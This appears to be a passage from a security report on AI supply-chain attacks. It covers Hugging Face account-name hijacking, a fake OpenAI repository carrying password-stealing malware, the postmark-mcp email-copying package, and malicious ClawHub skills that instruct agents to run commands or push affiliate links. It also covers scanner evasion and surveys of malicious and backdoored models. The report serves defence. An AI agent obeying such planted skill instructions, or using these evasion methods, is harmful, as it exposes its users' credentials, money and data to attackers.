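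Renaming an account has the same effect as a transfer. In 2023 the security company Legit Security renamed a test account from "high-rep-account" to "new-high-rep-account" and found that anyone could register the old name (*Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted*). The company called the attack "AIJacking" and noted that it works on datasets as well as models.

The original owner can prevent this by keeping the old account, even if it is empty, or by registering the old name again right after giving it up. A reply in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username* says that Hugging Face neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names. Owners may not know that they need to hold on to the old name. A March 2025 copy of Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* explains who may move a repository and where to, but does not mention that a stranger could later claim the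 old name.

### The demonstrations on Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure

Vertex AI is Google's cloud service for building and running machine-learning systems. Its catalogue, Model Garden, lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps. A green check mark beside a model means Google has verified that the model can run on the service. Saraf and Balassiano compared the catalogue with the accounts on Hugging Face and found several models that still had the check mark although their authors' accounts no longer existed.

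The researchers registered one of these names and uploaded a model under the original model's name. The uploaded model contained code for a reverse shell, a connection from the machine running the model to the researchers' server that let them control the machine. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the endpoint environment, the part of the system that runs the model and answers requests to it.

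This environment was a dedicated container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud, so the researchers had not broken into Google's wider systems. But if the model were toothfAIry, for example, the container would receive patients' images, and an attacker could probably copy them or change the diagnoses.

Saraf and Balassiano repeated the demonstration on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications. They again found several models whose authors' accounts no longer existed, registered one of the account names, and gained access to the endpoint when the service deployed their model. This gave them the endpoint's permissions, and they describe the access as a first point of entry to the customer's Azure environment. An attacker's further access would depend on what the customer allowed the endpoint to do, and the researchers do not report going any further. After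 each demonstration, they removed the backdoor from the model's repository.

The two exercises show that large cloud services would run a stranger's code because the stranger held the right account name. Saraf and Balassiano do not report any attacker doing the same. MITRE rates "Masquerading" as "Realized", but that entry also covers other kinds of disguise, so the rating does not show whether any attacker has used this method.

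### How one catalogue passes a model to another

Customers of the cloud services may never visit Hugging Face. They choose a model from a catalogue run by Google or Microsoft, and the catalogue gets the files from Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2025) announced in May that customers could deploy more than 10,000 models from its site through Azure AI Foundry. Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, lists thousands of models that came from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano found several models on Kaggle that were open to the same attack, but don't name them or say how many there were.

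If a model catalogue fetches a model by name each time a customer deploys it, the customer gets whatever the name's current owner has uploaded. The operator can avoid this by storing its own copy, which a later owner of the name cannot change. But if the operator makes its copy after an attacker has taken the name, the catalogue may keep distributing the altered model even after Hugging Face removes the attacker's upload.

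Saraf and Balassiano searched GitHub for code that downloads models from Hugging Face and checked whether the accounts named in it had been deleted and were free to register. They report "thousands" of exposed repositories, including some well-known projects. In one popular project, the exposed name was the default model, so users who did not choose a model could run an attacker's model without typing its name. The researchers also found such names in model cards, documentation and example notebooks.

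They give no precise count and do not separate models by deleted authors from transferred models. The "thousands" could include many abandoned projects that nobody runs, so the figure does not measure how many people an attacker could reach. Legit Security's earlier search, which relied on archived copies of Hugging Face's website, found only tens of exposed accounts. Both figures could be right, because thousands of projects can refer to the same few accounts, and Legit Security suspected that the archive had missed many exposed accounts.

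### What the companies changed

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans Vertex AI's catalogue daily for orphaned models, whose authors have disappeared, and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which stops customers from deploying them. This should catch most names that have been free for a while. An attacker who registers a name within hours of its deletion might still get past the scan, because the author would seem to exist again by the next day. The scan also has to check the author's account separately from the model, because a transferred model's old address still works. Saraf and Balassiano do not explain how Google does this. In September 2025, they still described Kaggle's exposed models as an immediate risk.

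SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that Palo Alto Networks notified Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describes a change only at Google.

Microsoft has since introduced a safer way to supply models, a preview collection on Microsoft Foundry that Hugging Face (2026) described in July 2026. Microsoft downloads each model's weights from Hugging Face once and stores them in Azure. Customers deploy the stored copy, so a later change of owner on Hugging Face does not affect them. Microsoft accepts only safetensors files and normally fixes or leaves out models that need outside code to load. These rules would probably have stopped the researchers' reverse shell.

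Microsoft's checks would not stop altered weights, because they compare the weights with the published model card, and whoever holds the account writes that card. Microsoft's announcement describes one collection and does not mention Unit 42's research, so it does not show whether or when Microsoft dealt with the models found in 2025.

### Whether old names were still available in 2026

Hugging Face had known about the problem since 2023, when Legit Security recommended that it permanently retire old names, as GitHub did for some names. Hugging Face replied that it already had a mechanism for popular names. According to The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, the mechanism retired names automatically for the most popular models and datasets, but staff had to retire less popular names by hand.

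Legit Security was able to register the Hugging Face name "sberbank-ai" after the organization that had used it renamed itself "ai-forever". The organization's models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. Hugging Face added the old name to a list of blocked names only after Legit Security reported the problem. The Information quotes a claim that an attacker could have corrupted hundreds of thousands of apps. That number seems too high if it comes from the download figure, because one app can download a model many times, and only apps that still used the old name were exposed.

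The 2025 demonstrations showed that some names in major commercial catalogues were still available two years later. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a study of public apps on three hubs using data from September 2024 to December 2025, reports that Hugging Face "allows reusing deleted account names". It recommends that hubs follow GitHub and restrict the reuse of names whose takeover would do the most damage. Hugging Face had fixed several of the reported problems by the time the paper appeared in June 2026, but the paper does not list name reuse among the fixes. Old names were therefore probably still available in the first half of 2026, apart from those that Hugging Face had retired.

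Gu and colleagues also found that an earlier holder of an account name could gain access to a later holder's app. Hugging Face hosts web apps, called Spaces, and gives users a temporary access token for each private app. An attacker could register a name that a company was likely to want, create a private app, obtain a token, and delete both the app and the account. If the company then registered the account name and created an app with the same name as the deleted one within 24 hours, the attacker's token would give access to it.

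This attack looks hard to target at a particular company. Of the 8,462 organizations with apps on Hugging Face, 4,329 had the same name as an organization on GitHub, so an attacker could often guess a company's account name. App names would be harder to guess, because only 515 of those organizations' 10,548 apps, or about one in 20, had exactly the same name as one of their GitHub repositories. The attacker would also have to keep registering and deleting the account to have a valid token when the company signed up.

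In a related attack, someone can take over an app's web address while its author's account still exists. Hugging Face builds these addresses by joining the account name and the app name with a hyphen, so "user/app-name" and "user-app/name" get the same address. When the first app is deleted, the holder of the account "user-app" can claim its address, and any website that displayed the old app will display the attacker's instead. Gu and colleagues found 152 websites that displayed Hugging Face apps, nine of which were open to this attack. They contacted eight of the nine.

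### Why pinning a commit stops the attack

Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to pin each model to a commit. A commit's identifier is a hash of its contents, which include a record of the files and the previous commit's identifier. An attacker who registers DentalAI and uploads an altered model creates new commits with new identifiers, so a download pinned to the old identifier fails.

If the attacker uploaded an exact copy of the model's old history, the commit identifier would exist again, but the script would receive the original files. The table compares a script that uses only the name with one that also gives the commit.

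| Situation | Name only | Name and commit |
|---|---|---|
| The author still has the account | Latest version | Chosen version |
| The author has deleted the account and nobody has claimed the name | Download fails | Download fails |
| The model has moved to a new owner and nobody has claimed the old name | New owner's latest version | Chosen version, from the new owner |
| An attacker has claimed the old name and uploaded an altered model | Attacker's version | Download fails, or returns the original files |

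Pinning to a branch such as "main" or a version label such as "v1.0.0" does not work, because the attacker can use the same labels in the new repository. The pinned commit also has to come from before the takeover. Someone who first downloads the model from the attacker and then pins it will keep receiving the attacker's files.

A pinned script does not receive updates, including corrections to faulty weights. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found changes to the model files in about a third of 52,227 language-model repositories, so this is a real drawback. It is somewhat smaller than that figure suggests, because many developers publish new versions in separate repositories, and an unpinned script that requests the old repository by name would miss those too. Someone at the company still has to look for updates, test them and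 change the identifier in the script.

The other drawback is that downloads can suddenly fail. If an attacker claims DentalAI after the transfer, a clinic's pinned tool stops working even though the real model is still available from Dentalligence. This is inconvenient but much better than wrong diagnoses from an altered model, and it prompts the clinic to investigate. The clinic can avoid the failure by replacing the old name with the new one while the redirect still works, as Legit Security recommends.

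Few projects pin their models. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel looked at 50,000 leading open-source projects on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's software. They rated 1,618 of these unsafe, 48 partially safe and two safe. Most of the unsafe projects are probably not vulnerable to this attack now, because it also requires a model's author to have given up their account name. But the projects have no protection if an author does so later, or if an attacker steals the author's password.

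Developers can check their own code with Bandit, a free security scanner for Python. Its *B615* check flags downloads from Hugging Face that have no commit identifier, including those pinned only to a branch or label. It does not check whether the author's account still exists, so a company would need a separate check for account names that no longer work or that redirect.

Pinning cannot bring back a model that its author has deleted. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model and then keeping a copy in storage the company controls. This prevents both the takeover and the failed download, but the company has to pay for the storage and update the copy itself. If it makes the copy with Hugging Face's duplication feature, the model's history is merged into a single commit, so the old commit identifier no longer works and the company has to pin its scripts to the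 new one.

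## The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 and malicious agent tools

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found password-stealing malware in one of the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. The repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, copied a model that OpenAI had released in April. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes the attack. Unlike Saraf and Balassiano's demonstrations, it didn't require an abandoned account name, only a plausible one and download and like counts that made the copy look popular.

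### The copied model card and the added script

OpenAI's real model, openai/privacy-filter, finds and removes personal information in text. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI meant it for developers who want to build privacy protection into their applications. The fake repository's model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF about the model. The one difference was an instruction to download the whole repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

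HiddenLayer calls this typosquatting, though the address contained no misspelling, unlike the one in PoisonGPT, which was missing a letter. The part after the slash was identical to OpenAI's, and "Open-OSS" sounds like a company's account for open-source software. To recognize the address as fake, visitors had to know that OpenAI's account is called "openai".

The script loader.py first set up a dummy model, made up some data, and displayed false training results so that it appeared to work. A function named as if it checked the files for damage then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The command downloaded more programs, which requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the final program, and started that program. On Linux and macOS the hidden step failed without an error message, so only Windows users were at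 risk.

The last program stole browser passwords and login cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, files with keys to other computers, and screenshots.

The malware needed to run only once, so deleting the repository afterwards would not have helped. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had started the script on Windows to wipe the computer and, from a different machine, replace every password and key that had been stored on it. Login cookies are especially useful to a thief because a website treats whoever presents one as already logged in and may not ask for a password or a second proof of identity. If a victim was logged in to Hugging Face, the thief could perhaps have uploaded files to the victim's real account, much as Lanyado could with the access tokens he found.

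Pinning a commit would not have protected these users, because the harmful command was on another website, where the attacker could change it at any time. Insisting on safetensors, the safer format for weights, would not have helped either, because visitors started the script themselves.

### Six more repositories and a possible link to another campaign

HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six repositories that an account called anthfu had uploaded on 24 April, two weeks earlier. The scripts fetched their command from the same page that Open-OSS/privacy-filter used, so the attacker could change what all seven repositories did by editing that page.

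The anthfu account gave its repositories names like DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Bonsai-8B-gguf but did not pose as a company. Several of the names suggested compressed or modified versions of well-known models. Volunteers publish many such versions on Hugging Face, so users expect to get them from strangers, and checking whether the account is official helps little.

One of the web domains used in the attack had distributed a different program in April. That program contacted a server that the security company Panther had linked to a malicious package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. HiddenLayer concludes that the two campaigns are "possibly linked". The Hacker News adds that the npm package installed ValleyRAT, a remote-control program that researchers attribute only to the Chinese hacking group Silver Fox. HiddenLayer names no group, and a shared server is weak evidence for attributing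 the attack to one, because criminals also rent and resell servers.

Hugging Face confirmed that Open-OSS/privacy-filter broke its terms of service and removed it, by early on 8 May at the latest.

### What the 244,000 downloads measure

The repository reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its best evidence is the names of the 667 accounts that liked the repository. Of these, 504 combined a first name, a surname and three digits, 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fitted neither pattern. Some of the 667 accounts also followed anthfu.

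The evidence that the downloads were inflated is less direct, because HiddenLayer does not break them down in the same way. But 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is nearly four per second, which would be remarkable for an unknown account's copy of a specialized tool. Whoever arranged the likes also had an obvious reason to inflate the downloads.

The number of infected computers couldn't be estimated from the download count even if the count were accurate. Anyone who downloaded the files without running the script was safe, as was anyone who ran it on a Mac, and one person can download a repository many times. HiddenLayer gives no estimate of how many computers the malware infected.

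A reader could easily mistake the download figure for a count of victims. In its first notice, published while the repository was still online, HiddenLayer wrote "likely artificially inflated" right beside the figure. The summary at the top of its full report mentions over 200,000 downloads without that warning, which comes much further down. The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* both kept the warning.

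The false numbers probably still had a real effect, because the trending list shows repositories to people who were not looking for them. The Open-OSS attacker reached the top of that list, apparently by using a few hundred fake accounts and a program that repeatedly downloaded the same files. Mithril Security had imagined a wealthy attacker reaching the top of a different list, Hugging Face's leaderboard.

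### Reputation inflation with real and invented users

MITRE ATLAS has an entry for this general method, *AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation*. It lists downloads, favourable GitHub ratings, and other projects that depend on the attacker's as ways to make a harmful component look trustworthy.

Open-OSS fits the purpose of that entry better than its details. MITRE describes "real adoption signals" and authentic history, but nearly all the likes for Open-OSS seem to have come from fake accounts. In July 2026, two months after the attack, MITRE still rated the technique only "Demonstrated", possibly because of this difference or because it had not yet added the case to its catalogue.

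The difference also affects how a hub can stop such attacks. It can look for fake users, and in this case more than 98% of the account names followed two simple patterns. A more careful attacker would vary the names, but would still need hundreds of accounts to act at about the same time. If the users are real and the early versions work, the hub has nothing false to find until the harmful version appears.

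### Rug pulls and the postmark-mcp package

MITRE calls the switch from a harmless version to a harmful one a rug pull. Its *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* explains that the switch works because people examine a component most carefully when deciding whether to use it. Later updates often arrive automatically, and nobody looks at them as closely.

In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp impersonated the official MCP server for Postmark, an email-sending service. An MCP server is a program that gives an AI assistant access to an outside service through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A developer with the username phanpak copied the official server's code, which was available on GitHub, and published it on npm under the same name. The copy let users send email through Postmark by asking their assistant.

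In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address he controlled. Koi Security, which discovered this, points out that the emails could include password resets, invoices and confidential documents. Each email still reached its intended recipient, so the assistant had no sign of the copying. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. That stopped new installations, but installed copies kept forwarding emails until users removed them.

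The case combined a rug pull with a package name copied from Postmark. According to Koi, the developer used his own name and had a GitHub profile full of real projects, so he was not impersonating another person. But a package with the official name and code would easily be mistaken for Postmark's own.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload of postmark-mcp to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the harmful version to 17 September. If both are right, the harmless versions were on npm for only two days, and the developer probably planned the theft from the start, although Koi speculates that he may have had money troubles or received an offer. Koi's account also suggests that developers had come to rely on the package over a long period, and warns that such a tool can be legitimate "for months" before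 it turns harmful, but the dates do not support this for postmark-mcp.

The short period also makes it harder to say how many people the package affected. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, which gave 300 organizations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Koi presents this as a guess. No data supports the 20%, and the calculation treats every download as a separate organization. Some downloads may have come from automated systems that copy each new version of every package, and this package had more than a dozen versions within days.

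Pinning does help against a rug pull. A user who had fixed the package at version 1.0.15 would not have received the harmful line.

### Skills on ClawHub

In early 2026, attackers published malicious agent tools in far greater numbers on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw. OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. It can read and change files, run commands, and use its owner's accounts. Users extend it with skills, which are packages of written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious skills, mentions people connecting OpenClaw to their workplace chat, bank accounts and social media, all of which a harmful skill can then reach.

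Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the emergency response team of the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven attackers uploaded 386 malicious skills. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarizers and office tools, and a few used misspellings of ClawHub's name.

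Most of them came with 500 to 700 lines of documentation, which Antiy CERT suspects the attackers wrote with AI. The installation section falsely stated that the skill would not work without a certain helper program. Windows users got a link to an archive on GitHub and its password. The attackers had password-protected the archive so that antivirus software could not inspect it before the user opened it. Mac users got a command to copy, which installed Atomic Stealer, a program that takes passwords, files and cryptocurrency.

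People who experiment with AI agents are good targets for this trick because they are used to installing several extra components before a new tool works, and one more does not seem strange.

Other skills worked without that trick. One posed as a weather assistant and did email its users a forecast, but it also sent the attacker a settings file where OpenClaw kept the keys to paid AI services.

Researchers disagree about who follows the false instructions. Antiy CERT describes people deceived into running a command themselves, while Unit 42 describes skills containing instructions for the agent to run it. Both could happen with the same skill, depending on how much the owner lets the agent do alone. If the agent runs the command, its owner may never see the request.

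### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Counts of malicious skills vary with who counted and when. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it examined, or about 12%. Of the 341, 335 used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer. SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution* gives a count by another security company, Acronis. Antiy CERT's total of 1,184 is the highest.

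| Counted by | Malicious skills | Accounts | From hightower6eu | From sakaen736jih |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 341 | not given | not given | not given |
| Acronis | close to 600 | 13 | 334 | 199 |
| Antiy CERT | 1,184 | 12 | 677 | 390 |

Antiy CERT counted 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history up to 5 February 2026, including those ClawHub had already removed. Koi had published its findings on 1 February, while the uploads were continuing. Many packages were near-copies of each other, so the number of distinct attacks was much smaller than 1,184. OpenSourceMalware found that hightower6eu had published 28 versions of a single skill.

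Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages (90%). The rule that accounts must be a week old to publish did little to prevent this, because it didn't limit how many packages each account could upload. A cap on uploads from new accounts would have slowed these two down considerably, though attackers could have got around it by opening more accounts a week in advance.

As with Open-OSS, attackers may have inflated the download counts for the skills, and downloading most of the skills did no harm until the user or the agent followed their instructions. According to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, one malicious skill, named "clawhub" after the registry, had 7,743 downloads before ClawHub removed it on 3 February. Antiy CERT found 60 packages from another account still online, with 14,285 downloads in total.

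### Malware hosted on Hugging Face

OpenSourceMalware traced 353 ClawHub skills from hightower6eu to files on GitHub, and other skills used text-sharing sites or the attackers' own servers. Although Acronis reported on Hugging Face and ClawHub together, the published accounts do not show that the skills fetched their malware from Hugging Face.

SecurityWeek describes two separate campaigns in which attackers used Hugging Face repositories to store malware for Windows, Linux and Android. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools*, one campaign attacked Vietnamese financial organizations with a malicious shortcut file. The file started a chain of downloads that ended with a program from a Hugging Face dataset repository, while the victim saw a picture of a cat. In the other campaign, a script downloaded a second script from Hugging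 Face and then installed a fake Windows security program.

The attackers in these two campaigns used Hugging Face as free storage at an address that security software is unlikely to block, since many companies need the site for their work. The victims did not have to be looking for a model or dataset, or even know what Hugging Face was.

The word "dataset" is misleading here, because nobody was going to train a model on the contents of that repository. "Poisoning" is also misleading in the title of Antiy CERT's report, which calls the ClawHub uploads a "Large-Scale Poisoning Campaign" because attackers filled a registry with harmful packages. None of the attacks in this section changed any training data. Open-OSS/privacy-filter, postmark-mcp and the skills all did their damage through code or instructions that ran on the victim's computer, and they would have left any AI model used alongside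 them unchanged. They are evidence that criminals exploit trust in hubs and registries, but not that anyone has published a poisoned dataset to plant a backdoor.

Malware probably suits these attackers better than poisoned data. A stolen password or wallet can make them money within minutes, whereas poisoned data makes them money only if somebody trains a model on it and puts that model to use, and the attackers can profit from how it behaves.

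### How ClawHub responded

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, soon added a way to report skills. Any logged-in user can have up to 20 reports open at a time, and ClawHub automatically hides a skill once three different users have reported it. Antiy CERT considers this necessary but far from sufficient, and argues that a registry also needs automated analysis and a team to respond to problems. The threshold is also low enough that an attacker who can create hundreds of fake accounts to like a repository could easily use three to hide an honest competitor's skill.

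ClawHub also began scanning new skills with VirusTotal's antivirus checks. Attackers could avoid detection by hosting their malware elsewhere. OpenSourceMalware describes skills that passed the scan because they contained only a link to the malware.

A second scanner, ClawScan, checks what a skill requests. On an audit page from February, ClawHub (2026) reports that the language model gpt-5-mini rated a skill for working with Hugging Face harmless because the skill requested only the program and access token that its stated purpose required. This kind of check could catch a weather assistant that reads a file of keys, but it is less likely to catch a request for a helper program that comes with a plausible reason.

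Unit 42 studied the registry from February to May 2026, with both scanners in place, and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May, offered help with a website for financial traders and used the same kind of false requirement as the winter skills. ClawHub's automated checks had passed one and given no verdict on the other. This failure is worse than missing a new method, because more than 300 earlier skills had followed the same pattern and researchers had been describing it publicly since February.

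A skill called omnicogg got past the scanners because many of them skip very large files. Its author put the harmful command at the start of a text file and added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters after it. *Anatomy of a Deception*, by JFrog, another security company, reports that the skill was downloaded over 5,000 times in 19 days. JFrog published its warning in March, but omnicogg was still available in mid-May. A registry could prevent this by rejecting any file that is too large to scan. This would have little effect on honest authors, who rarely need 22 megabytes of documentation.

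The last two skills contained no malware in the usual sense. One, letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator could buy the token first at the lowest price and later sell it to outsiders, who might mistake the agents' activity for real demand. The other, money-radar, gave advice on banks and brokerages. Before answering any question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website and told the agent to always use its links, which earned the publisher a commission.

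Unit 42 reported all five skills, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. The researchers describe only the skills they found and do not estimate how many others remained.

On 1 June ClawHub announced a partnership with the chip company NVIDIA, which is to provide documentation of what each skill does and an analysis tool that will run on all of them. A reviewer who reads money-radar's instructions can see that it always recommends the publisher's links. But the list of products is on the publisher's website, so the publisher can change what the agent recommends after the review without uploading a new version of the skill.

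## How common look-alike names and malicious models are

The attacks on Hugging Face described so far were discovered one at a time, so they show what attackers can do but not how often they do it. Researchers have tried to measure this by searching the site for names that resemble well-known ones and by scanning large numbers of models for harmful code.

### Look-alike names on Hugging Face

In June 2025, at the software conference Internetware, Ningyuan Li and colleagues presented the first large study of typosquatting on Hugging Face. They compared model names with those of the 100 most downloaded models, and dataset names with those of the 100 datasets then trending. They also searched organization names. The figures in the last two columns of the table are the study's percentages multiplied by its totals.

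| | Examined | Look-alike names | Judged suspicious or deliberate | Approximate number | Share of all examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% | 164 | 1 in 6,200 |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% | 264 | 1 in 830 |
| Organizations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% | 14 or 15 | 1 in 8,800 |

The search covered most of the site's models, since *TypoSmart* (2025), a paper on detecting typosquatting, gives a total of 1.1 million for January 2025. But the search was limited to imitations of the most popular models and datasets, so an imitation of a specialized medical dataset's name would not appear in the table.

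The three percentages measure different things, so they don't show that datasets are much worse than models. The figure for models covers "suspicious and harmful characteristics", while the one for organizations requires explicit malicious intent. The 264 datasets are a projection from a sample that the researchers checked for signs of intentional impersonation. A dataset with a look-alike name may contain the same rows as the original, perhaps because the uploader only wanted the downloads.

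Edit distance, the usual measure of how similar two names are, is the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other. "EleuterAI" is one edit from "EleutherAI". "Open-OSS" is four edits from "openai", even ignoring capitals. A search for names within one or two edits would therefore have missed the most successful known imitation. It would also have missed Wood's false organizations, because their names were spelt correctly and the site had no real accounts to compare them with.

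Such a search also finds many legitimate names. Google's "bert-base-cased" and "bert-base-uncased" are only two edits apart. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, found that small changes to a name are part of the normal convention, whereas in ordinary software packages they are a sign of typosquatting. It concludes that conventional detectors will miss attacks that exploit this convention. The study could not cite any typosquatting incident involving a pre-trained model. The Open-OSS attack in 2026 would count as one if the term covers names that merely sound right.

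*Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) describes a 2016 experiment in which a student, Nikolai Tschacher, uploaded packages with slightly misspelt names to three software registries. More than 17,000 machines ran his code, half of them with administrator rights. Programmers often type package names by hand, but they probably copy most model names from a web page, so misspellings may fool fewer people on Hugging Face.

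### Counting malicious models

Estimates of how many models are malicious vary widely, mainly because the surveys count different things. In an early survey, JFrog scanned PyTorch and TensorFlow Keras models on Hugging Face and found about a hundred with some form of malicious functionality, according to Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024). JFrog said this number excluded false positives, yet *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) describes only ten of the models as "truly malicious". Both could be right if the other ninety or so contained working attack code that their authors had uploaded as a demonstration.

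JFrog closely examined one of the ten models, which gave its uploader remote control of any computer that loaded it. The researchers loaded it on a lab machine stocked with fake secrets to attract the attacker.

Protect AI, whose scanner Hugging Face also uses, counts more broadly. Its *4M Models Scanned* (2025) treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the author intended, because an attacker can disguise harmful code as harmless. That rule is sensible for warning users, but it makes the total a poor measure of how many models are malicious.

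Two academic surveys looked more specifically for attacks. *Models Are Codes* (2024) introduced MalHug, a tool that searches for suspicious code in model files and in the scripts that load datasets. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) ran each model and recorded its requests to the operating system. It counted a model as malicious only if the model did something observably harmful, such as opening a connection to an attacker. It also reports MalHug's result.

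Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites another JFrog figure, 400 models containing malicious code. The table compares these counts with an earlier one by Protect AI.

| Survey | Models examined | Models counted | Share | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, early scan | over 400,000 | 3,354 | 0.8% | Able to run arbitrary code |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 | 3.7% | Any unsafe or suspicious issue |
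| MalHug, reported by Ali and Case | over 705,000 | 91 | 0.013% | Malicious code |
| JFrog, reported by Trend Micro | over 1 million | 400 | under 0.04% | Malicious code |
| Ali and Case | 105,000 | 41 | 0.04% | Harmful action when run |

The highest share is nearly 300 times the lowest, mostly because Protect AI used a broader definition. The three surveys that looked for attacks all found fewer than one malicious model in 2,000.

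Ali and Case's survey, the most recent, covered models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They also scanned 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other hubs, and found nothing malicious on either. Attackers may prefer Hugging Face, the largest hub, though at its rate one would expect only about 12 malicious models on ModelScope and four on Kaggle.

### False alarms and researchers' tests

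Most of the warnings users see on Hugging Face are false alarms. JFrog examined every model that the site's pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of them harmless. One of the harmless files was named THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl ("FP" stands for false positive). The scanners had flagged a common Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can misuse it, but many image-recognition models need it to load. JFrog was promoting its own scanner as the remedy, so it had an interest in reporting a high figure.

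Independent researchers have since found much the same. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that each had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the pickle files in these repositories and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers classed all 21 "unsafe" files as benign, including one from a project with about 600,000 downloads a month.

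A third of the files were marked "caution" and every "unsafe" label was wrong, so users of popular models have little reason to take the warnings seriously. The result also suggests that malicious pickles rarely become popular, although some could be among the files labelled "safe" or "caution".

The most popular models don't represent the whole site well. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) analysed the 4,023 most downloaded of 555,755 repositories and claimed a 2% margin of error based on that sample size. That calculation requires a random sample, but the study selected models by downloads. Even with a random sample, a margin of two percentage points would be far too wide to measure something that affects one model in several thousand.

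Lists of flagged models also contain files that nobody uploaded to do harm. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) covers 16,977 flagged models taken from Protect AI's public database in January 2026. Protect AI had reported 51,700 nine months earlier, and the totals presumably differ because they use different thresholds. Code on GitHub mentions 3,757 of the models in the paper. The most frequently mentioned is a test model made by Hugging Face, which projects mainly use to test their software automatically. The flagged model with the most fine-tuned versions is YOLO11, an image-recognition model in the account of its maker, Ultralytics.

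Therefore, although the study found flagged models in more than 5,000 code repositories, not all of those projects were necessarily compromised. The finding does show that the warnings have little effect on what programmers do. Nguyen and colleagues extracted recurring code patterns and found none that checked where a model came from or whether its files had changed.

### How many were real attacks

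Ali and Case describe two of their 41 malicious models as real-world malware. One opened a reverse shell and had been downloaded 108 times in its three days on the site before they detected it. The other collected information about the computer and sent it out. Two in 105,000 is about one in 52,500, but with so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly one in 15,000 to one in 430,000.

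The survey probably also missed some real attacks. On 24 April, within the period it covers, the account anthfu uploaded the six repositories linked to the Open-OSS attack. Their malware was in a script that users had to start themselves, whereas Ali and Case's tool looks for attacks that start when someone loads or runs a model.

The number of malicious files is also a poor measure of how many people they harm. Wood writes on 5stars217 that he worries less about the existence of malicious models than about the hosting site's features that lead people to run them. He expects most harmful files in the enormous repository to be "random files" that nobody will ever execute. On that view, one fake organization that a company's engineers have joined matters more than many demonstrations that open a calculator.

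### Poisoned data and altered weights

None of these surveys can count poisoned datasets or models with altered weights. Ali and Case's method depends on a model doing something unusual on the computer, such as starting a program, and PoisonGPT does not do this when it names the wrong astronaut. Code scanners have the same limitation, and Trend Micro calls conventional code analysis "ill-suited" to finding backdoors in models. Protect AI's database has a category for backdoors, but it covers hidden changes to a model's architecture, and none of the 289 models that Nguyen and colleagues checked closely fell into that category.

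In October 2025 Hugging Face added results from VirusTotal (2025) to its file pages, including those of datasets. This should help users avoid ordinary malware stored in a dataset, but it will not catch the reviews in the earlier example, which contain "blue harbour lamp" and a false label, because each review is only a line of text.

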